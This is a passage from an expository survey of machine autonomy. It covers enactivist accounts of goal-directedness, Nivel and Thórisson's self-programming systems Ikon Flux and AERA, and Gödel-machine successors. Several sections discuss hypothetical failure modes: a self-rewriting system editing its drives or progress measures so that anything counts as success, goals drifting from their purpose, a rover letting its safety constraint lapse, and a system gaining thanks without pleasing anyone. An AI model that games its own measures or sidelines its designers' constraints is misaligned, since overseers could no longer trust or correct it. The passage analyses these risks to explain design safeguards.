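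On their account, behaviour is truly goal-directed only if the goal shapes it from start to finish. A person who comes across a 50-euro note was not walking down the street to find it, but they do bend down to pick it up. During the action, the agent must be able to compensate for small disturbances, such as a gust of wind, and to change its method if something blocks the way.

The ending matters most, because it shows whether success and failure make any difference to the agent. After succeeding, the agent should move on to something else within its wider goals. After failing, it may adjust its technique, try another method or abandon the goal for a different one. Repeating the same action can also be reasonable, as when someone knocks on a door several times. A broken washing machine that keeps running the same programme does not qualify, because the result doesn't affect what it does next.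 A machine that just halts doesn't qualify either, even if it records that it has failed.

Barandiaran and Rama apply these requirements to a well-known mistake that infants make at around 8 to 12 months. An adult hides a toy in place A several times, and the infant finds it each time. The adult then hides it in place B while the infant watches. After a delay of a few seconds, the infant searches in A again. On their account, the infant is pursuing the toy, but a tendency to search in A, which comes from the memory of earlier movements, conflicts with a tendency to search in B, which comes from the memory of seeing the toy hidden there.

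There is evidence for several of the requirements. Infants change direction if an experimenter moves the box as they approach it, and after searching in the wrong place they look more at the people around them. Many start searching in B after several failed trials. But Barandiaran and Rama found no study of how infants deal with obstacles in this task. They rely on personal reports from psychologists for the claim that some infants go straight from A to B after failing, so the example is more useful for illustrating their account than for testing it.

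A well-designed robot might appear to an observer to meet all these requirements. Barandiaran and Rama would still deny that its goals were its own if a designer had assigned them and failure had no consequences for the robot. Because the requirements describe only what goal-directed behaviour looks like, the claim that a system owns its goals depends on the earlier argument from precarious self-maintenance.

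Barandiaran and Rama also distinguish pursuing goals from being able to reorganise them. An agent that can reorganise its goals can commit itself to some of them, change its priorities and reshape the norms that guide it. This is close to structural autonomy, except that Barandiaran and Rama begin with an agent that maintains itself, while Nivel and Thórisson begin with a purpose supplied by people.

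### Does tending to persist give a system a reason to persist?

*E. coli* must avoid strong ethanol to survive. This does not obviously imply that the bacterium ought to survive, or that survival is good for it. A candle flame must avoid strong wind to keep burning, but few people would say that it has a reason to do so. The second premise of the argument moves from what helps a system persist to what is better for the system, and a critic can accept the facts about persistence but reject that step.

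Froese and Ziemke concede in a footnote that their claim does not follow necessarily, and suggest judging it by how coherent a theory it makes possible. In an extended abstract on value in enactivism, Barrett asks whether the approach has restored real purpose to biology or only found a more sophisticated way to explain the appearance of it. Barrett thinks adding adaptivity and agency does not settle this question. An account of how a system tracks danger to itself can be correct even if nothing is at stake for the system.

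Nave replies that persisting is not an optional aim for a bacterium, because to be that bacterium is to produce itself. Yet the bacterium can fail to do what this requires, whereas nothing can fail to obey a law of physics. The requirement is therefore a norm, since how the bacterium ought to behave can differ from how it does behave.

This explains how a standard could apply to a bacterium without anyone imposing it. But a flame can also fail to do what its continued burning requires. Nave relies on closure of constraints to exclude flames, though it is disputed whether that condition excludes all non-living systems. Even if it does, a critic could still ask why meeting the standard is good for the bacterium, and not only necessary for it to exist.

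The philosopher Christine Korsgaard accepts that things can be good or bad for animals, but she thinks acting for a reason also requires awareness that a standard applies to one's conduct. She attributes this awareness only to humans. Nave objects that enactivists want to explain such awareness, so they cannot assume it from the start. Someone can also act for a reason without knowing it.

In support of this, Nave points out that starving organisms break down their energy stores and then parts of their own structure, such as muscle, and use what this releases to repair other parts. An engine without fuel stops because it cannot burn its own casing to rebuild its pistons. Nave concludes that an organism is both the reason for its activity and the cause of it.

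Starvation shows that the activity comes from within the organism, which supports the condition of asymmetry. But it doesn't show that survival is a reason for anything unless one already accepts that survival is good for the organism. The argument supports norms that no observer chose better than it supports reasons in Korsgaard's sense. Whether a machine could have even these norms depends partly on whether it could be precarious in the way an organism is.

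### Goals that do not serve survival

People surf and play backgammon, which do little to keep them alive. They also take deadly risks, and some plan their own deaths. Such a plan can be skilful, adapt to obstacles and succeed or fail by its own standard. If all norms came from biological self-maintenance, it would be hard to explain how an action could succeed as a plan but be a complete failure for the organism.

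Defenders of the theory could argue that every goal contributes to survival, at least indirectly. Games, for example, might train useful skills. Such a benefit is hard to rule out for any particular game, but the argument can't explain a plan to die.

Barandiaran and Rama instead propose a second kind of self-maintenance, in behaviour. They compare a habit to a river that carves its own bed, since a deeper bed channels more water, which deepens it further. Repeating a habit strengthens the connections in the brain and the muscles that support it, and people may also arrange their surroundings to suit it. Other researchers have explored the idea with simulated robots.

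Barandiaran and Rama see a single habit as more like a parasite than a subject. But habits can depend on one another, as the routines of a teacher or a parent do, and together they can form a sensorimotor identity with its own conditions for survival. An action can then be good or bad for this network of habits, regardless of its effect on the body. Surfing may be central to someone's way of life even if it adds nothing to their life expectancy. A smoker's next cigarette maintains a habit while damaging the lungs, which the theory can describe as a conflict between two sets of norms.

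The objection about persistence also applies to habits. A habit that reinforces itself tends to continue, but people would be better off without many of their habits. Barandiaran and Rama partly avoid this problem by basing norms on the whole web of habits, so that a habit can be bad for the identity it belongs to. They still need to explain why it is good for that identity to continue.

Goals that oppose the identity itself are also hard to explain through self-maintenance. Someone may set out to abandon an entire way of life, and suicide ends the web of habits along with the body. Dying for a cause does not maintain a person's identity, even if it is true to who they are, because no process remains after death to keep the identity going.

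A more modest theory would hold that only self-maintaining systems can have goals of their own, while learning, culture or accident may determine what those goals are. This would allow for surfers and martyrs, who pursue goals that don't help them survive. But self-maintenance would then explain very little about why a system has one goal rather than another, so anyone who wanted to build a machine that forms its own goals would need a separate account of how it arrives at them.

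## Goals rebuilt by programs that write programs

Nivel and Thórisson proposed in 2009 that people give a machine a few drives and leave it to work out most of its goals. The machine produces the missions, plans and skills that serve those drives by continuously writing new programs and rewriting old ones. They call this process self-programming and offer it as a definition of autonomy that engineers can build from.

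### From cells to programs

Maturana and Varela's definition of an autopoietic machine applies most readily to chemistry. Nivel and Thórisson kept its wording but gave each term a counterpart in software.

| Term | In a living cell | In a self-programming machine |
|---|---|---|
| Component | A molecule, such as an enzyme | A program that produces or modifies other programs |
| Process | A chemical reaction | The execution of a program |
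| Network of processes | Metabolism | The graph of programs that take one another as input and write further programs |
| Space | Physical space | The computer's memory |
| Topological domain | The region inside the membrane | The domain in which the machine can observe and control the writing of programs |

On this mapping, planning means writing a plan and a program to carry it out, and learning means improving existing programs. A new mission for the Mars rover would be a set of new programs that define its goals, limit its use of resources and measure its progress.

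The topological domain covers only code that the machine can write while observing and controlling the process. A membrane encloses a cell's molecules, but a computer's memory also contains device drivers and libraries that the machine did not write, so being in memory does not by itself make a program part of the machine. The rules and syntax for writing programs define the domain at a low level, and the programs that generate goals and plans define it at higher levels.

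The analogy with a cell is weakest at the boundary. A cell makes its own membrane, but in Nivel and Thórisson's prototype the boundary with the world is conventional software, such as device drivers and programs for processing sound and video. The self-programming part can use this software but cannot read or change its code. Nivel and Thórisson claim only structural autonomy for their design. The *Implementation of DEvelopmentAl Learning (IDEAL) Course* from LIRIS, a French computing laboratory, goes further and argues that self-programming can achieve constitutive autonomy.

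The mapping also leaves the machine without a purpose. Engineers often give a machine a utility function that measures how well it is doing. Under operational closure, Nivel and Thórisson define this function as the set of the system's behaviours, some of which rewrite others. Two programs that endlessly rewrote each other could satisfy that definition without achieving anything.

Since survival means little to a computer, Nivel and Thórisson fill the gap with success in a mission, such as discovering interesting facts on another planet. This means they cannot use the argument that self-maintenance creates norms, because the mission matters only if people have made it matter. (Whether a machine needs a stake in its own survival is a separate dispute.)

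### How the machine observes its own rewriting

Nivel and Thórisson set four conditions for a structurally autonomous computer system:

1. It is situated, which means that it senses and acts in a world.
2. It works in real time.
3. It relies on models, and these models drive what it does.
4. It is operationally and semantically closed.

The machine needs models because a program cannot sensibly rewrite another program without a description of what that program does, its likely effects, how much time and memory it needs, and when it is worth running. Other models describe things in the world, including the machine itself.

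The term "semantic closure" comes from theoretical biology. DNA describes a cell's proteins, and some of those proteins read the DNA. The cell needs these proteins to use the description, and it makes them by following the description. In Nivel and Thórisson's version, operational closure is the continuous writing of programs, models and goals. Semantic closure is the continuous observation and control of that writing, by means that the writing produces. For example, a rover might write a routine for steering round boulders and another program to measure whether the routine saves time. If the measurements proved unreliable, it could rewrite the measuring program too.

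The machine's code falls into three categories. The first consists of programs, such as the steering routine, that act on the world or on the machine's own code. The second contains models and goals, such as a prediction of how long a route will take and the goal of reaching a certain rock. The third holds past, present and expected states, including the machine's inputs and outputs.

Nobody knows how to make such a system arise from nothing, so programmers have to write its initial code, which Nivel and Thórisson call the bootstrap segment. It includes models, drives, examples of behaviour and some programming skills.

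### Ikon Flux

Nivel and Thórisson's prototype, Ikon Flux, had been in development since 1998. It consists of a programming language and an executive, the software that runs programs in that language. Conventional languages suit human programmers, but the structures programmers write in them are practically impossible to recover from the compiled code in a computer's memory. Programs in Ikon Flux explicitly specify what they respond to and what they produce, and they consist of 64-byte fragments.

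Each program contains a pattern and instructions for what to do when something matches it. All the programs run in parallel, and the executive looks for matches across the whole memory. Programs are themselves objects in that memory, so they can match and rewrite one another. When the executive finds a match, the program can write new code or change three control values of existing objects:

- resilience, which controls how long the object lasts
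- intensity, which controls its use as input to other programs
- activation, which controls whether it runs as a program

A rover might have a program whose pattern matches any shape that moves while the rover is standing still. If a waving tentacle matched, the program could write a record of a moving object. A second program that responds to such records could then write a goal to photograph it. Nobody would have written a rule about aliens, though someone might have written the pattern for moving shapes.

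Objects in Ikon Flux have limited lifespans, so the network has to keep renewing whatever it needs, as the invented chemical network had to replace its gates and catalysts. But in Ikon Flux, programmers built in this decay.

The executive also keeps a record of what the programs do. Whenever a program calls a function, the executive adds an object representing that process. When the process ends, another object records how long it took, what resources it used and which program, if any, ended it. Other programs can respond to these records as they would to anything else in memory. For example, one could find steering routines that repeatedly finish late and lower their activation.

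Such self-inspection is easier if the components are small. *From Constructionist to Constructivist A.I.* (Thórisson, 2009) argues that larger components take more intelligence to understand. Components may also need to be small for speed, because a program that controls a process must run much faster than the process. *Achieving Artificial General Intelligence Through Peewee Granularity* (Thórisson and Nivel) estimates that a system that reacts in a quarter to half a second may need components that run in a few processor cycles. However, Thórisson could not say whether self-construction requires components that small.

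The system also has to work out which programs are useful. Ikon Flux does this with a state space in which each dimension refers to a process, such as finding a particular kind of rock. The system rates an object along a dimension by how much the object contributed to the process's success or failure, and uses the rating to calculate the object's control values. A program that often helps to find rocks can therefore become more active. Programmers supply some of the dimensions, and the system adds others as it discovers new phenomena.

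A goal is a set of regions in this space. The system needs a distance function to tell whether it is getting closer to a goal. Programmers generally cannot write this function in advance because they do not know what dimensions the system will add, so the system has to construct it from the programs it started with.

### From the bell to salivation

The executive can supply the distance function for drives. Nivel and Thórisson represent a drive as a "pregnance", a term they took from the French mathematician René Thom. A pregnance is a process, such as hunger or fear, that affects a whole animal and targets an abstract kind of thing. A very hungry dog will eat anything edible, so its hunger targets food in general. The goal of eating a particular bone is one instance of that pregnance.

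To give Ikon Flux hunger, a programmer would write two objects. The first specifies the target, any state in which hunger is less intense than it is now. The second is a program that changes the intensity according to a biological model. The executive finds the quickest chain of rewriting that leads from an object to a fall in intensity, and the time this chain takes is the object's distance from satisfying hunger. If seeing a bone led to chewing after two seconds and to less hunger a minute later, the bone would be 62 seconds away from satisfying hunger.

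Pavlov's famous experiment shows how something new can become relevant to a drive. A dog that repeatedly hears a bell before it gets meat eventually salivates at the bell alone. Thom's interpretation was that hunger "invests" the bell, which comes to stand for the meat. Nivel and Thórisson describe how Ikon Flux could reproduce this:

1. The system starts with a model of eating and digestion in which salivating makes a positive contribution. It already responds to meat by salivating.
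2. The bell rings, the meat arrives and the system salivates. The system rates each event by its contribution to satisfying hunger.
3. After several repetitions, learning programs detect that the same events recur with similar ratings.
4. Other programs turn this pattern into a new program, which calls the function "salivate" whenever the bell rings.
5. The satisfaction of hunger reinforces what the system has learned.

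In Nivel and Thórisson's account, one event means another if observing either one has the same or analogous effects within the system. The bell now means meat, at least as far as salivation is concerned. The executive can also reason backwards from a goal to ways of achieving it, so the system might later form a new goal of going to places where bells ring, to satisfy the hunger it already had.

This process depends on repetition, because the system has to detect that the bell regularly precedes the meat. The alien on Mars may appear only once. The system could still notice the waving tentacle as an unusual form, but it would have no history connecting tentacles with its mission's success. For new goals and plans, Nivel and Thórisson also relied on programs they wrote by hand, which draw analogies with what the system already knows. They do not report testing the Pavlov example, so it shows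 how a drive could make new things relevant but not how well the method works.

### The theatre trial

In 2005, a system called Loki, built with Ikon Flux, controlled the stage machinery for *Roma Amor*, a play at a science museum in Paris. In rehearsals, Loki adjusted its reactions in response to the director, and it then worked unsupervised during live shows. It had to cope with noise, varied equipment, changes in the actors' behavior, and script changes during performances. Loki contained about 300,000 objects on average and ran for a total of 20 days.

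Financial and time pressure prevented a formal evaluation, but Nivel and Thórisson conclude that the trial confirmed their theory can work in practice. They also conclude that a system based on it can adapt in real time over short and long periods, and can be reliable enough to work with a theatre crew for weeks. Rewriting speed scaled well as they added processors, but computer networks severely limited how much work the system could handle.

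The trial is reasonable evidence that Loki could run a show, but much weaker evidence of structural autonomy, because Nivel and Thórisson do not compare Loki with a conventional control system or describe any goal it generated. Loki's successful adjustments could have come from its initial code and the director's instructions, with self-programming adding little. Thórisson and Nivel state elsewhere that systems built in Ikon Flux learn new skills and integrate them with existing ones, but they give no measurements.

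Thórisson also acknowledged that Loki had shown how much work remained on constructing, debugging and analysing such systems. In 2013, Nivel and Thórisson still thought the field lacked good principles for self-programming. Pissanetzky (2011), in *Emergent inference, or how can a program*, was more sceptical: he thought computers were as dependent on humans as ever, and that self-programming systems such as Ikon Flux did no better than the rest.

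### Drives that stayed fixed

Nivel and Thórisson kept the drives in Ikon Flux fixed. Structural autonomy includes rebuilding motivations, so if the drives are the machine's motivations, the prototype met only part of the definition.

Nivel and Thórisson also kept the "architectural" code fixed. This code looks for larger structures among the programs. An "organism", for example, is a group of programs that is operationally closed for a set of functions, and an "individual" is one that is semantically closed for a pregnance. In principle, the system could find among its own programs a set that sustain one another and serve its hunger. They had written specific programs for this purpose but had not found a general method.

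Their wording suggests that the restrictions belonged to that stage of development, but there is a good reason to keep drives fixed. A semantically closed system can rewrite the programs that measure its progress. If it could also rewrite its drives, it could make almost any change count as progress. For example, a hungry system could edit the program that sets how hungry it is and never look for food.

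Later work kept the drives fixed too. AERA, the successor to Ikon Flux, develops under drives that programmers supply, as Thórisson explained in MIRI's *Kristinn Thórisson on constructivist AI* (2014). His *Machines with Autonomy & General Intelligence* (2017) compares a designer who gives a machine its drives to evolution, which gave living things drives to survive and reproduce. He wanted designers to provide drives so that their machines would serve their intended purpose.

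Even when a system's drives are fixed, the goals it derives from them can stop serving their original purpose. *Approaches and Assumptions of Self-Programming in Achieving Artificial General Intelligence* (Thórisson, Nivel and colleagues, 2012) classes Ikon Flux among the approaches in which derived goals may become logically independent of the original ones. For example, a rover might learn to keep its lenses clean because this helps it find rocks, and continue to clean them during a mission that needs no cameras. The goal would then no longer serve the rover's drives, although nobody had intended this.

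Thórisson and colleagues also distinguish three levels of self-programming. At the first, a system combines a fixed set of basic actions into new programs. At the second, it also creates new basic actions. At the third, it can change the principles by which it does both. More levels make a system more flexible but less stable and harder to analyse. They add that even a third-level system relies on something it does not rewrite, because the regress must stop somewhere.

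### Proof or experiment

A machine that rewrites itself needs a way to tell whether a change is an improvement. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) proposes a strict test. A Gödel machine can rewrite any part of its own software, but only after proving that the change is useful.

It starts with a program for acting in the world and another that searches for proofs. It also has axioms that describe its hardware, its initial software, its utility function and whatever its designers know about the environment. The proof searcher looks for a rewrite together with a proof that

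u(switch now) > u(keep the current code),

where u is the utility the machine can expect. Keeping the current code includes continuing to search, so the right-hand side takes account of every rewrite the machine might find later.

Suppose the machine would earn a reward of 100 if it never changed its current code, and a rewrite available today would earn 110. If the machine could expect 115 by continuing to search, today's rewrite would fail the test. Schmidhuber proves that any rewrite that passes is globally optimal, meaning that making it now is better than waiting for an alternative. The result holds only relative to the utility function and the axioms, and the axioms must be consistent. The machine also has to ignore any improvement it cannot prove, even one that would work.

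A Gödel machine can change its utility function, but only if it can prove that the new function is better according to the old one. For example, it might adopt a simpler function that is quicker to calculate if it could prove that doing so would earn more of the original reward. Its goals can therefore change only in ways that serve its previous goals, a guarantee missing from the rover that kept cleaning its lenses.

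Nivel and Thórisson rejected proof as impractical because it would require a complete formal description of the problem and the machine, including its hardware and operating system. They thought this was far beyond the engineering methods of the time. Computers were also changing so fast that engineers would need universal standards, which take at least two decades to establish.

Schmidhuber had already answered a related objection, that proofs make little sense in an uncertain world. The axioms can include probability theory, so the machine can prove statements about expected rewards, and they can allow for hardware errors. The machine also only has to prove which option is better, without calculating exact utilities. This addresses uncertainty, but not the work of describing a real computer. Schmidhuber observes that one can fully describe any abstract model of hardware, but Nivel and Thórisson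 were worried about actual computers and their software.

Thórisson and colleagues preferred an experimental approach, giving up provable optimality for a system that could work with partial knowledge. Their machine would model its own parts and revise those models from experience. For example, it could learn how its sensors normally behave, then detect a fault and adapt to it. But a change that looks good in the situations the machine has met may fail in the next one. The researchers concede that, without strong guiding principles, a self-programming system may do worse than a conventional program because it has more ways to go wrong.

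Proof has become more practical since 2009. In *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (2026), AI agents search for a faster version of an existing program and a machine-checked proof that the two are equivalent. They found verified improvements in separate functions and in whole applications. Equivalence is easier to prove than higher utility because it requires no axioms about what a rover might meet on Mars. But a proof of equivalence cannot justify a new goal, since the new program has to do the same job as the old one.

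*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a compromise in which the system accepts a change if a statistical test supports it, and limits the risk of ever accepting a change that is not an improvement. With a limit of 5%, for instance, it could allow a 2.5% risk of error on the first test, 1.25% on the second and half the previous amount on each later test, so that the total never exceeds 5%. The guarantee depends on the tests being valid, and it applies only to the objective someone has specified.

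### Rewriting the evaluator

Other successors to the Gödel machine rely on experiment, as Nivel and Thórisson did. In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), an agent that runs on a language model edits its own code, and tests determine whether the new version performs better. According to *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026), the agent's score rose from 20% to 50% on part of SWE-bench, a collection of real programming problems. This is much clearer evidence of self-improvement than the theatre trial provided. But the language model and the goal of writing better code stayed the same, and the agent could not change the process that explored different versions of it.

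*Hyperagents* (2026) extends the method by letting an agent rewrite the procedure that generates its modifications. This resembles the third level of self-programming, at which a system changes the principles by which it writes programs.

*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) also allows the evaluators to change. Its search runs in stages, and a single evaluator judges the agents throughout each stage while the system develops alternatives. At the end of the stage, an alternative replaces the current evaluator only if it scores better on a fixed set of examples with known answers or human judgements. After a replacement, the system erases the scores that depended on the old evaluator, because they reflect a different standard.

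On DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, the best agent from this search solved 82.1% of tasks not used in the search, compared with 75.0% for the best agent from a search with fixed evaluation. Iacob and colleagues included the fixed examples to prevent the kind of drift others had found in self-rewarding systems. The agents can change how they judge one another's work, but not the examples that determine which judge is best.

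## Changing subgoals under fixed drives in the AERA architecture

Ikon Flux controlled a stage show but was never formally evaluated. Its successor, AERA, was tested in two documented experiments, in which it watched people hold an interview and then took over from one of them. *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues, 2013) describes the design and the results. AERA evaluates changes to itself by experience rather than proof, unlike the Gödel machine, which co-author Schmidhuber had proposed earlier.

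AERA rebuilds its skills and the goals it derives from its drives, but the drives stay as people wrote them. The 2009 definition of structural autonomy also required a machine to rebuild its motivations, but by 2013 Nivel, Thórisson and their colleagues were arguing that a machine should not be able to do this.

### Autocatalysis, endogeny and reflectivity

AERA stands for Autocatalytic Endogenous Reflective Architecture, and each adjective refers to a design principle.

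AERA loosely resembles an autocatalytic set in chemistry, a collection whose members help produce one another and so sustain the whole set. AERA continually adds and deletes its own components as a side effect of running. Most of these components are models, small pieces of code that each link a cause to an effect. A model's wrong prediction can prompt the creation of new models. However, models do not build other models directly. Fixed algorithms in the executive, the software that runs the system, build them from what the system has observed.

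Endogeny means that the system's behaviour results only from its own operation and goals. An operator cannot control an AERA system directly but can give it instructions, which it evaluates using what it knows. People still write its initial code, which Nivel and colleagues call the seed and which includes its drives. Endogeny therefore describes how the system runs after it leaves the laboratory and does not cover the origin of its purposes.

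Reflectivity means the system can inspect and rewrite its own structure. As in Ikon Flux, the executive keeps records of what the programs do, so AERA can learn about its own operation the same way it learns about the world.

Nivel and colleagues still define autonomy as operational and semantic closure, but they no longer present their work as biologically inspired in any important sense. They wanted to control machinery such as robots, cars and power grids.

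### From a drive to a subgoal

Each model has a left-hand pattern, which describes a cause, and a right-hand pattern, which describes its effect. Suppose a rover has a drive to bring rocks to a collection point. One of its models could have "the rover grips a rock and carries it to a place" on the left and "the rock is at that place" on the right. AERA uses such a model in a cycle:

1. If an observation matches the left-hand pattern, AERA runs the model forwards and predicts the right-hand pattern. A rover that is carrying a rock to the collection point predicts that the rock will be there.
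2. If a goal matches the right-hand pattern, AERA runs the model backwards and produces the left-hand pattern as a subgoal. A rover that needs a rock at the collection point acquires the subgoal of gripping and carrying one.
3. A monitoring program compares each prediction with what has happened by its deadline, and raises or lowers the model's reliability.
4. If reliability falls below a threshold, AERA stops using the model's predictions but continues to check them, so the model can recover. Below a second, lower threshold, AERA deletes it.

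Subgoals can match the right-hand patterns of further models, which produce further subgoals, until a subgoal is a command that a motor or other device can carry out. The drives are at the top of this chain. A drive such as "keep operating successfully" does not correspond to anything a sensor can detect, so programmers write top-level models that connect it to something observable, such as a reward from the owner.

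AERA does not pursue every subgoal it produces. Before pursuing a subgoal, it simulates achieving it and predicts the consequences, if time allows. If two subgoals would achieve the same goal, AERA cancels the one with the lower expected value. It also compares expected values when pursuing one goal would make another fail.

AERA starts learning when a prediction fails or a goal succeeds unexpectedly. It searches its recent observations for earlier events that might explain the outcome and turns these into new models. AERA assumes that causes come before their effects, but this doesn't prove that a particular earlier event caused the outcome, so many of the new models will be wrong. Some of the new models become preconditions, which predict whether another model will succeed or fail and can stop AERA from using it.

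### How AERA ranks its models and jobs

Nivel and colleagues define a model's reliability as

reliability = e⁺ / (e + 1),

where e is the number of predictions that AERA has checked and e⁺ is the number that came true. One correct prediction out of one gives a reliability of only 0.5, while 99 out of 99 gives 0.99. The formula therefore discounts short records. A new model has little influence until its predictions have come true several times, which is why Nivel and colleagues think AERA needs no special protection against harmful additions to its code.

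If a goal or prediction depends on a chain of models, its likelihood is the product of their reliabilities. Two models with reliabilities of 0.9 each give a likelihood of 0.81, and the likelihood falls quickly as the chain gets longer.

AERA also has to choose what to compute, because it never has time to apply every model to every input. It treats each such application as a job and ranks the jobs with three formulas:

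urgency = 1 − h / (H + U)

expected value = urgency × likelihood

priority = utility of the model × expected value of the input

Here h is the time left before the input's deadline, H is the longest time left for any input, and U is a positive constant that keeps the least urgent input from scoring zero. AERA also lowers a goal's likelihood if it expects the desired state to come about by other means.

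AERA calculates a model's utility differently for forward and backward jobs. For a forward job, it divides the highest expected value among the model's unachieved goals by the highest such value for any model. For a backward job, it does the same with the model's predictions. AERA therefore spends more time on predictions relevant to its current goals, and on goals that its predictions suggest it can reach.

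The formulas rank ways of serving the drives, but they do not assess whether a drive is worth serving.

### A rover with a broken gripper

Suppose the rover's grasping model has made 18 correct predictions out of 19, which gives it a reliability of 18/20 = 0.90. The rover also has a pushing model, which it acquired after accidentally knocking a rock into the collection point. AERA had not expected this success, so it looked for a cause and found the collision. The pushing model has since made 6 correct predictions out of 9, for a reliability of 6/10 = 0.60.

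If each model leads directly to one subgoal with an urgency of 0.5, grasping has an expected value of 0.5 × 0.90 = 0.45 and pushing has 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.30. Both would get the rock to the collection point, so AERA cancels the pushing subgoal, which has the lower expected value, and the rover reaches for the rock. If working out the next step towards grasping has a utility of 0.8, its priority is 0.8 × 0.45 = 0.36.

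Then the gripper breaks. Every failed attempt adds one to e and nothing to e⁺. After 11 failures, the grasping model's reliability is 18/31, or about 0.58, and its subgoal is worth 0.29, now slightly less than the pushing subgoal. The drive to collect rocks has not changed, but AERA works backwards through the pushing model and produces new subgoals, such as getting behind the rock and clearing a path in front of it.

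AERA could react before eleven failures have occurred. Its devices report the commands they carried out, which may differ from those they received. If the gripper reported that its fingers had barely moved, AERA could connect this report with the failure and build a precondition that blocks grasping whenever the same report appears. A long record of success also doesn't protect a model for long once circumstances change, because AERA decides whether to suspend it using a temporary reliability score calculated from a fixed number of trials.

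Returning to the old skill might be harder. Nivel and colleagues acknowledge that AERA has no curiosity, meaning it does not form hypotheses and test them by experiment. If engineers repaired the gripper, the rover might keep pushing rocks, because as long as pushing worked, nothing unexpected would prompt it to try grasping them. AERA can also delete models it has not used for a long time, which could include the grasping model.

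### Learning to hold an interview

Nivel and colleagues tested AERA on conversation because conversation involves many simultaneous events and depends on timing. Their system, S1, observed two people in a kind of video conference, where each saw the other as an animated figure across a table of objects. S1 received data on their movements, the words detected by a speech recogniser and the pitch of their voices. It then replaced one of them and had to continue the conversation in the same way.

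In the first experiment, an interviewer told an interviewee to pick up coloured cubes and spheres and put them somewhere else. The seed contained four basic commands (move the hand, grab, release and point) and models of what they do. It also contained categories for the objects, speech and roles, and a few top-level goals. One goal was to please the interviewer, which Nivel and colleagues defined as getting a "thank you" or a new question.

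S1 watched the people take about 17 turns over about 2.5 minutes. It could then play either role, and the researchers found no errors in the videos of its performance. It had learned to point when it said "there", and to use "it" for the object most relevant to its current goals. It had also learned that it could get an object moved by asking the interviewee. The seed contained models only for moving things by hand, so this is good evidence that AERA can find a new kind of subgoal for a goal it already has.

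In the second, much harder experiment, the interviewer asked about recycling, using objects such as a glass bottle, an aluminium can and a newspaper. The people had a vocabulary of 100 words, and S1 received no grammar or list of permitted sentences. It watched for about 20 hours (about 8,000 turns), and again the researchers found no errors afterwards. They attribute the longer training mainly to the greater variety of sentences.

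They also gave the interview a time limit, and S1 saw the interviewer interrupt as the limit approached. When S1 later took over as interviewer, the interviewee deliberately gave unusually long answers to the first questions, which S1 had never seen anyone do. S1 predicted that the interview would overrun and its goals would fail, so it interrupted. Copying the earlier interviews would not have led S1 to interrupt at this point, because the interruptions it had seen came near the end.

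The experiments are less convincing as evidence of general ability. Two of the developers played the interviewer and interviewee, and in the second experiment S1 talked to one of the people it had watched. Nivel and colleagues expected its skills to carry over to other people but did not test this. The recordings of S1 in the second experiment lasted tens of minutes per role. At the pace of the conversations it had observed, half an hour would contain about 200 turns, and a system that made a mistake in 1% of turns would have about a one in eight chance of making none in that time.

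Nivel and colleagues also did not compare S1 with another learning system or test a version without one of the three principles, so it is hard to tell how much each principle contributed. AERA had functions for managing its own workload, such as changing the thresholds for suspending models, but S1 did not use them.

Neither experiment tested whether AERA can rebuild its drives. S1 found new ways to earn a "thank you", but did not have to decide whether a "thank you" was worth earning. For the second experiment, the researchers added models that rewarded the interviewer for getting the interviewee to speak, and the interviewee for speaking. A machine that rebuilt its motivations would have had to create similar models itself.

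### Keeping motivations out of reach

Nivel and colleagues describe AERA's autonomy as bounded. AERA must meet the requirements and constraints of its mission with limited time, memory and knowledge, and its architecture prevents it from rewriting some of its own code. They exclude the management of motivations from rewriting because a system that could change it might bypass its designers' constraints. Fixed drives had looked like a limitation of the prototype in 2009, but by 2013 they were a deliberate safeguard.

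But fixing the drives does not guarantee that the system will satisfy them. In AERA, a constraint is a kind of drive, and AERA settles conflicts between goals by comparing their expected values. Suppose the rover has a constraint to stay out of a crater and a goal of fetching a rock from inside it. If the constraint had an expected value of 0.40 at that moment and the goal had one of 0.45, the rover would drive in. Programmers can reduce this risk by assigning the constraint a high likelihood, but its expected value also depends on urgency, which changes over time.

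When AERA has too much to do, it or a second AERA system that supervises it can also lower the priority of some drives. This leaves the drives as the programmers wrote them but delays or cancels the subgoals that serve them. A rover that kept giving its safety constraint a low priority would behave much like one that had deleted it. Nivel and colleagues had built this function, but S1 did not use it.

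The top-level models that connect drives to observable signs are another weakness. A "thank you" is a reasonable sign that an interviewer is pleased, but people also say it out of politeness or to end a conversation. A system could become very good at getting thanked without pleasing anyone, even though its drive had not changed. S1's conversations were probably too simple for the difference between being thanked and pleasing someone to matter.

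### Is autonomy without drives of one's own only partial?

In *Cognitive Architectures and Autonomy*, published the year before the report on AERA, Thórisson and Helgason (2012) compared nine cognitive architectures, which are designs for combining many mental abilities in one system. They noted that the Greek root of "autonomy" means giving oneself one's own law, but they used a weaker working definition, in which an autonomous system performs tasks under unforeseen conditions and learns to better achieve its high-level goals. They imagined an exploration robot that could go to Mars, the Amazon or the deep sea without special preparation. It would have to learn how to survive and explore in each place, but its creators would have given it the goal of exploring.

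Thórisson and Helgason scored the architectures on how well they operate in real time, manage limited resources, learn, and improve how they learn. Ikon Flux came first with 17 points out of 20. CLARION, LIDA and NARS each scored 15, and ACT-R, a well-known model of human thinking, came last with 6. Thórisson and Helgason treat the scores as only indicative, and Thórisson was one of Ikon Flux's developers. None of the four criteria concerns where a system's goals come from, so an architecture whose drives never change could get full marks.

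Duch, Tan and Franklin (2012) edited commentaries on the review, published under the same title with a response from Thórisson and Helgason. Cristiano Castelfranchi, a cognitive scientist, pointed out that a system is always autonomous from something and in some respect. It might be free to plan, for example, but not to choose what it plans for. He considered "goal autonomy" crucial, meaning that a system follows its own motives instead of carrying out orders with some freedom over the means. AERA is mostly free over means, although this includes choosing subgoals that no programmer foresaw.

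In their response, Thórisson and Helgason thought that one kind of autonomy in their review might correspond to Castelfranchi's. They told another commentator that a fully autonomous system must make its own goals and decide whether to accept goals from others. AERA can decide whether to accept an instruction, but it cannot refuse a drive, so its autonomy is partial by the standard they set in 2012.

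Other commentators, Ryan McCall and Stan Franklin, warned that an agent altering its own architecture while running could break down completely. Thórisson and Helgason replied that this was true of random changes but not of changes whose effects the system had predicted and evaluated beforehand. AERA as Nivel and colleagues describe it relies more on keeping changes small than on evaluating them beforehand. It simulates subgoals before pursuing them, but it adds new models without testing them first, and their low reliability limits the damage they can do.

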